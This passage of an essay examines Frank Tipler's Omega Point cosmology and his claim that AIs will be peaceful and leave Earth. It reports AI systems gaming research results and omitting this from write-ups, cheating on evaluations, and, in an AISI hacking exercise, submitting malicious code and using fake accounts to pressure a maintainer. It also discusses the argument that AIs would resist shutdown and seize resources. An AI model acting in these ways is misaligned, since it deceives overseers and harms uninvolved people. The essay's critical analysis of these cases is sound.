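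But life has to stop the acceleration first. If dark energy is constant, most of the galaxies we can see are already too far away for a probe leaving today to reach, even at the speed of light, so life would have to halt the expansion of regions it cannot get to. The mechanism is also doubtful. By the usual calculations, this kind of annihilation is so rare at ordinary temperatures that it has probably never happened in the observable universe. Turning matter into light also would not change the energy of empty space. Tipler has since left the details to others. According to *Frank Tipler on the Ultimate Rocket, Ultimate Energy Source, and Ultimate Future*, an account of a 2023 talk, he told a room of engineers that he was describing what physics allows and that they should "figure out how to do it".

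Dark energy might weaken on its own. The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which is mapping tens of millions of galaxies. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, give a verdict of "Not Proven". They explain that in 2025 the DESI data, combined with data on exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang, differed from constant dark energy by 4.2 standard deviations (sigma). The figure fell to between 3.2 and 3.4 after astronomers improved their measurements of the exploding stars. Physicists normally require five sigma before claiming a discovery, and 3.2 amounts to odds of about 5 to 1.

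Later results are mixed. The South Pole Telescope paper *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds that two of the three supernova samples now give less than 3 sigma evidence for changing dark energy. But Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a new catalogue that again favours change, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large survey don't quite fit the standard theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by DESI's result. But the cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

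Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe may never collapse. In the model that Lahav and Shah plot, matter dominates again in about 6 billion years and the universe keeps expanding for ever, more and more slowly. A collapse needs something extra, such as dark energy that turns negative. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fitted such a model in *The Lifespan of our Universe* and got a total lifespan of 33 billion years, which would leave about 19 billion. Lahav and Shah say the data do not favour the collapsing models they considered.

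A collapse would not prove Tipler right either, because an ordinary collapse has event horizons and crushes everything in it. Negative dark energy would make even an infinite universe collapse, and life could never fill such a universe. Dark energy could also fade without life's help, so evidence that it is fading would not show that life plays the part Tipler gave it.

### From an assumption to a proof

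In 1989 Tipler assumed that the universe could support life for ever, and asked what would follow if life took up the option. That leaves open whether life will. An architect can show that a house will stand for a thousand years if somebody repairs the roof every decade, but this does not show that anyone will repair it. The contents page of the 1994 book lists a "Proof of the Eternal Life Postulate", but Tipler told Horgan that in the book he had only explored the consequences of survival. He said he could now prove the theory from the laws of physics, and outlined the proof:

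1. Quantum mechanics obeys unitarity, which implies that information is never destroyed.
2. Black holes slowly evaporate, as Stephen Hawking showed, and one that evaporated completely would destroy information.
3. The universe must therefore end before any black hole has evaporated completely.
4. If there were event horizons at the end, a limit on information discovered by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein would force the universe's entropy (its disorder) down towards zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids that, so there are no horizons, and the universe ends in an Omega Point.
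5. Only intelligent life can get rid of the horizons, so intelligent life will survive to the end.

*Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) argues that unitarity requires that intelligent life survive, and calls the principle a form of teleology, or purpose in nature. *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (Tipler, 2012) argues that the laws of physics make the technological singularity (a rapid rise to superintelligence as machines design better machines) inevitable, and that no life can survive without it. Tipler explained to Horgan that flesh-and-blood humans cannot exist in a universe smaller than the Planck length, so something far more intelligent has to be there.

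If all five steps were right, life would survive, because the laws of physics would require something that only life could bring about. Step 2 is the weakest, because most specialists now expect the radiation from a black hole to carry its information away. If they are right, a black hole can evaporate completely without breaking any law of physics, and the universe need not end.

*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026) proposes something close to step 3, that the universe ends before any black hole can create a paradox about lost information. But Ngo offers this as a conjecture to test and gives life no role in it. In Ngo's account, the paradox arises once a black hole has lost half its entropy, well before it disappears, so Tipler's deadline would be too late. Both deadlines are far off, since Ngo puts the halfway point at 10⁵⁸ billion years or more for the black holes astronomers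 have found.

The proof implies that if we are the only intelligent life in the universe, nobody can destroy all intelligent life, however many weapons they have. Nothing in ordinary physics would stop them, so this seems a better reason to doubt one of the proof's five steps than to stop worrying about weapons.

The proof also gives little support to forecasts about AI, because the singularity could be inevitable and still be a million years away. It doesn't imply that humans in particular will survive either, since machines that had wiped us out would count as intelligent life and could steer the collapse of the universe without us.

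### The critics

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed the 1994 book in *Nature* and called it a masterpiece of pseudoscience. The physicist Sean Carroll, writing in 2009, thought well of Tipler's early work on relativity but called the later Tipler a crackpot. Horgan had dismissed the theory as untestable, and when he repeated the charge in 2024, Tipler replied that the theory follows from laws physicists have already tested. Tipler added that the investor Peter Thiel had paid for an apparatus to look for an unusual field in the afterglow of the Big Bang, and that it detects the expected signal every time. But such a signal would at most be evidence about the early universe and could not show that life will control its end.

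The philosopher Graham Oppy thought the book was full of fantastic speculations. He worried that the religious right would exploit a physicist's apparent endorsement, even though the book's doctrine offers them no support. The German philosopher Hans-Dieter Mutschler objected to trying to derive religion from physics, because physics does not address meaning or purpose. Tipler's comparison with food is a partial answer. We can learn from physics what a mind needs to exist, as we can learn from biology what a body needs. It is much less clear that we can learn from physics whether a computer at the end of time would deserve worship.

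### What the essay keeps and drops

| The essay | The Omega Point theory | Does the essay's claim need the cosmology? |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun will destroy the Earth | The universe will end in a collapse | No |
| Only machine minds can live in space | Machines carry life everywhere, and no flesh survives the final heat | No |
| AI will arrive in about twenty years | Superintelligence must exist before the end | No, and the theory sets no useful date |
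| AIs will be peaceful | AIs must be ethical | No |
| AIs will leave the Earth | Life must take control of all matter | No, and the theory counts against it |
| Living people can become downloads | The last computers emulate the dead | No, but both need the pattern theory |
| The AIs will save us all | The Omega Point resurrects everyone | Only if "save" means for ever |

The essay keeps the Omega Point theory's ideas that a mind is a program, that machines will colonize space, and that computers can rescue people from death. It leaves out God, resurrection and the claim that physics guarantees the outcome. Tipler remained interested in the larger theory. At a July 2025 colloquium on whether to leave space to AI, he discussed AI together with the far future of the universe, according to Turing Church's *Frank Tipler's summary of his recent talk at the Terasem Colloquium* (2025).

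The theory would be a problem for the essay's prediction that the AIs will leave the Earth "and never look back", because in the theory life eventually has to engulf the whole universe, including the Earth. The AIs might not need our planet until long after the Sun had destroyed it, but the theory does not rule out an earlier return.

The other difficulty is that if the Omega Point will resurrect everyone, the last people on Earth could refuse to become downloads and still live again. When Horgan asked whether AI might destroy us, Tipler said he was not worried, because superintelligent machines would know that they could bring us back. Killing us would only be "putting us on ice". The essay contains no hint of resurrection, so its readers have to take death as final. Its title suits the theory better than the essay, because in the essay the AIs save only those who live long enough to join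 them.

The essay's case for leaving the Earth does not depend on the Omega Point theory, and someone who rejects the theory could accept every premise of the essay. If the universe keeps expanding, the last stars will burn out in roughly 100 trillion years, and without some scheme like Tipler's or Dyson's, the downloads would eventually run out of energy and could not live forever. They would still have more than 10,000 times as long as the Earth has before the Sun engulfs it.

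## Whether AIs would be peaceful

Tipler's promise of rescue depends on people and AIs getting along until the Sun threatens the Earth. If AIs wiped out humanity this century, nobody would be left to become a download. He expects the two to get along, partly because he thinks AIs will be peaceful by nature and partly because he thinks they will leave Earth. His case for their peaceful nature starts with human history.

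### The decline of violence

Tipler says Pinker has "established" that violence falls as technological civilization advances. Pinker presented the evidence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He mostly measured violence as a rate, such as killings per 100,000 people, because a larger population will have more killings even if each person is safer. In western Europe, the annual homicide rate fell from tens per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1. Pinker estimated that war killed around 15% of people in prehistoric and tribal societies, compared with about 3% in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. Battle deaths worldwide fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year during the Korean War to less than 1 in the 2000s.

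Few people dispute the fall in European homicide. War is harder to judge because a handful of enormous wars cause most of the deaths, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence that another isn't coming. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb analysed two thousand years of conflicts and concluded that the true average death toll is probably at least three times the average in the records. They also found that the time since the last huge war does not affect the chance of another. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked at how readily states start conflicts and how far wars escalate. He found no long decline in either, though states started conflicts less readily after the Cold War.

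Pinker replied to Cirillo and Taleb that he had described a past decline and had never promised that it would continue. Tipler's argument depends on it continuing, and recent figures are discouraging. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Battle deaths in the early 2020s were several times higher than in the early 2000s, though still far below the Korean War rate.

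Tipler says the decline in violence is "clearly" due to science, which depends on a free and peaceful exchange of ideas. Pinker gives more weight to other causes, including governments that punish violence, trade, and the growing influence of women. He also credits the spread of reason, which is closer to Tipler's explanation. But homicide in England was already falling in the seventeenth century, when science had little effect on most people's lives. If science depends on peace, we should expect peaceful countries to have more science, whatever made them peaceful.

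Scientists also need peace only with their colleagues. The physicists at Los Alamos discussed their ideas freely with one another while they built the atomic bomb.

Even if Tipler were right about the cause, it's unclear what we could infer about machines from the trend. Human nature can hardly have changed in a few centuries, so most of the decline must come from people's circumstances, such as courts, police and markets. That suggests machines would behave well if their circumstances made violence against their interests. The economist Robin Hanson proposes roughly this, and wants contracts and law to handle conflicts between humans and machines, as they do between older and younger generations. But police can restrain a murderer because they are stronger than he is, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, doubts that machines much more powerful than humans would have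 a reason to respect human law.

### Minds without a tribe

Tipler blames human violence on our tribal past, and expects AIs to be different because they will be "born" as individuals. But solitary animals such as tigers also kill for food and fight for territory.

Today's AIs are not very individual either. A company trains one model and runs many copies of it, which have more in common than any two members of a tribe. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

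The argument also doesn't apply to human downloads, though Tipler says we have no reason to fear them either. A download copies a human brain, including any traits left by our tribal past. Chalmers expects emulated people to keep the basic values of their originals, and he counts this in their favour because we at least understand the flaws in human values. That is a sensible reason to prefer downloads to other AIs, but it is nearly the opposite of Tipler's.

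### Ethics from the rules of science

The essay has only one sentence on the scientific attitude of AIs. Tipler defended the idea more fully in his 2012 paper, *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, one of 26 responses to an article by Chalmers. He argues that science and rationality contain an ethical system, which will prevent AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so".

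He starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's account of scientific honesty. Feynman told graduating students in 1974 that researchers should report everything that might make their result wrong, and that above all they must not fool themselves. He called research without this honesty "cargo cult science", after Pacific islanders who built imitation runways and waited for cargo planes to land. Tipler's argument then runs:

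1. Feynman's rules describe how science works, and rational thought in general works the same way.
2. The rules tell people what they must do, so they are moral commands.
3. Any machine with human-level intelligence must therefore have this morality built in.
4. Destroying other rational beings would make the honesty that Feynman requires impossible.
5. So a truly intelligent machine will not destroy us.

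The writer Gwern Branwen objected to the paper in a comment under a LessWrong post by lukeprog (2012), *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*. Branwen compared the second step to noticing that rational people look both ways before crossing a street and concluding that looking both ways is a universal moral law. "Look both ways" is good advice for someone who wants to cross alive, just as "report your failed experiments" is good advice for someone who wants other people to help find the truth.

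Feynman's rules cover both honesty with oneself and honesty towards others. A mind that doesn't fool itself can reach almost any goal more easily, so we might expect very capable machines to be honest with themselves. But honesty towards others is useful to a machine only if it gains by their knowing the truth. A poker player, for example, needs to judge the cards accurately and hide that judgment from the other players.

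Branwen also challenged Tipler to find the morality in AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally rational agent. AIXI chooses the actions that it predicts will bring the most reward, and the reward can be for anything. Another commenter replied that AIXI exists only in theory and that a real machine of that kind might destroy itself. This reply weakens the example but gives no reason to think that working machines will be moral.

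The step from honesty to not killing is even weaker, because an AI that killed every human could still exchange honest results with other AIs. Tipler also concedes that human brains contain the same ethical system and that people do not always use it. People with that system have committed murder and genocide, so it is hard to see how it could make either impossible for machines.

Philosophers have a more careful version of Tipler's idea. Chalmers contrasts Hume's view of reason with Immanuel Kant's. Hume thought a rational mind could have any values, a view Yudkowsky also relied on. Kant thought some values were more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, machines that rapidly became more intelligent might rapidly become more moral too, and Tipler's conclusion could be true even though his argument for it fails.

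Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that machines might become more intelligent without becoming more rational in Kant's sense, since that kind of rationality may already include morality. If Kant is right, AIs would also be harder to control, because a sufficiently rational machine might reject the values its makers gave it. The AIs in Tipler's essay closely resemble a kind that Chalmers warns about. If a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, he says, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run.

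In his 2005 exchange with Kurzweil, Tipler had offered a reassurance based on physics rather than ethics. He said the laws of physics would constrain superintelligent machines, and that the machines would not want to break free anyway, because those laws require them to take over the universe and increase their power without limit. Physical laws do prevent a machine from travelling faster than light, but it could kill people without breaking any of them, as people already do.

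### How AI systems have behaved

In 2012 nobody could test whether intelligent machines would follow Feynman's rules. AI systems now do research, and some have broken those rules.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (David Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training AI. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look good. Their working notes show that both recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both exaggerated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but the write-ups misled mostly by omission,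 which is what Feynman warned against.

Cheating also spoiled an attempt to measure Sol's abilities. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails half the time. Sol tried to cheat on so many tasks that the estimate depended on how cheating was counted. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

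The AISI hacking exercise is a test of peacefulness as well as honesty. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

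Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation and found that the model often reasoned this way, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

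Other tests were more encouraging. UK AISI found that two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never sabotaged safety research on their own initiative, though it could not rule out that they behaved well because they suspected a test. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 showed has become less common across its released models over time, and hypothesizes that changes in training explain the improvement. If so, the models became more honest because developers worked on it, and Tipler cannot assume that smarter machines will be more honest without such work.

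Tipler could reply that these systems are not yet fully rational. The reply has some merit, since Mythos 5 fooled itself about its targets and a better reasoner might not have. But it makes his argument much less useful. If a machine must be honest and peaceful to count as fully rational, then fully rational machines are safe by definition, and we learn nothing about the machines companies will actually build. If rationality means something else, such as skill at reaching correct conclusions, Tipler still has to show that it makes machines peaceful.

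Either way, the reply leaves a period in which machines can do great harm but are not yet rational enough to refrain, and Tipler's essay includes no plan for it.

### Sharing the Earth with AIs

Omohundro's warning about machines that avoid being turned off and gather resources is part of a theory that Bostrom has also defended. The theory is that very different aims lead to many of the same instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any aim. Suppose an AI's only aim is to prove as many theorems as possible. It can prove more with extra computers and the electricity to run them, so it has a reason to acquire both. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its aim to writing poetry, because it would then stop proving theorems. An AI that makes medicines or paperclips would have the same reasons.

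The theory allows for AIs that don't seize power. An AI might have a modest aim that it can finish, care about what its owners want, or be too weak for a seizure to be worth trying. But the theory does show that a harmless-sounding aim is not enough to make an AI peaceful. Tipler's AIs begin on Earth, where they need land, metals and energy that people also use, and they would need far more of all three to build a fleet of spacecraft.

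In his 1994 book, Tipler gave an economic reason to expect this period to go well. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or repair 10 solar panels in an hour, while a person can write only one report or repair one panel. In the time the machine takes to repair a panel, it could write 10 reports. If it gives the person 5 reports to repair the panel instead, it has 5 left over, and the person gets 5 reports for an hour's work instead of 1.

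The theory compares trade only with no trade, but a much stronger party may do better by stealing the solar panels than by trading for them. Chalmers makes a similar point against Hanson, doubting that humans will have enough to offer AIs to make peaceful dealings the better option. People might also be unable to live on what they earned from trade if machines outbid them for land and energy. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by more than 80% between 1920 and 1960.

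Tipler also warned in 1994 that it would be unwise to enslave or murder intelligent machines, but he dropped this condition from the essay. He pointed out that the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* was friendly until people attacked him. But the monster then killed his maker's little brother, best friend and bride, none of whom had done him any serious harm. By Tipler's standard, a machine that can converse like a human for long enough is a person. Companies own their AIs, retrain them and shut them down, so if any AI meets that standard, we may already be breaking his condition.

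### Whether the AIs would leave

Finally, Tipler argues that there will be nothing to fight over once the AIs have the whole universe. He is right that space has far more resources than Earth. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that wants energy has a strong reason to go into space. Materials for use in space are also easier to get from asteroids and the Moon than from Earth, because their gravity is much weaker.

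But unlike a human emigrant, an AI can send a copy of itself into space and still remain on Earth. Tipler's argument requires every AI to leave, or at least every dangerous one, and it would be strange for all of them to abandon a planet full of factories, power stations and chips.

AIs that had left the Earth could also endanger people. Tipler says they may take planets apart, and the Earth contains about eight times as much material as Mars and the Moon combined. They might take the Earth apart last because of its stronger gravity, but that would only give us more time. AIs could even kill us without touching the planet, if they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors that blocked the Earth's sunlight.

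His comparison with the Rift Valley is not very reassuring. Parts of the valley are the "terrible desert" he describes, but it also has lakes, good farmland and cities, and people did want to go back. In 1904 the British colonial government moved Maasai herders out of the central Rift Valley to make room for European settlers. The settlers, whose ancestors had left Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, came back with better weapons than the Maasai had.

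If the argument doesn't assume that the AIs have good character, it requires them to leave Earth before they have a use for anything we need. It also requires that all the dangerous ones leave, that none come back, and that nothing they build in space cuts off our sunlight. Each of these might happen, but the size of the universe doesn't make any of them likely.

The argument is much stronger if AIs care about people even slightly. A civilization spread across the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving us the Earth and its sunlight, so a very weak preference for our survival might be enough. An AI with no such preference would have no reason to leave them to us.
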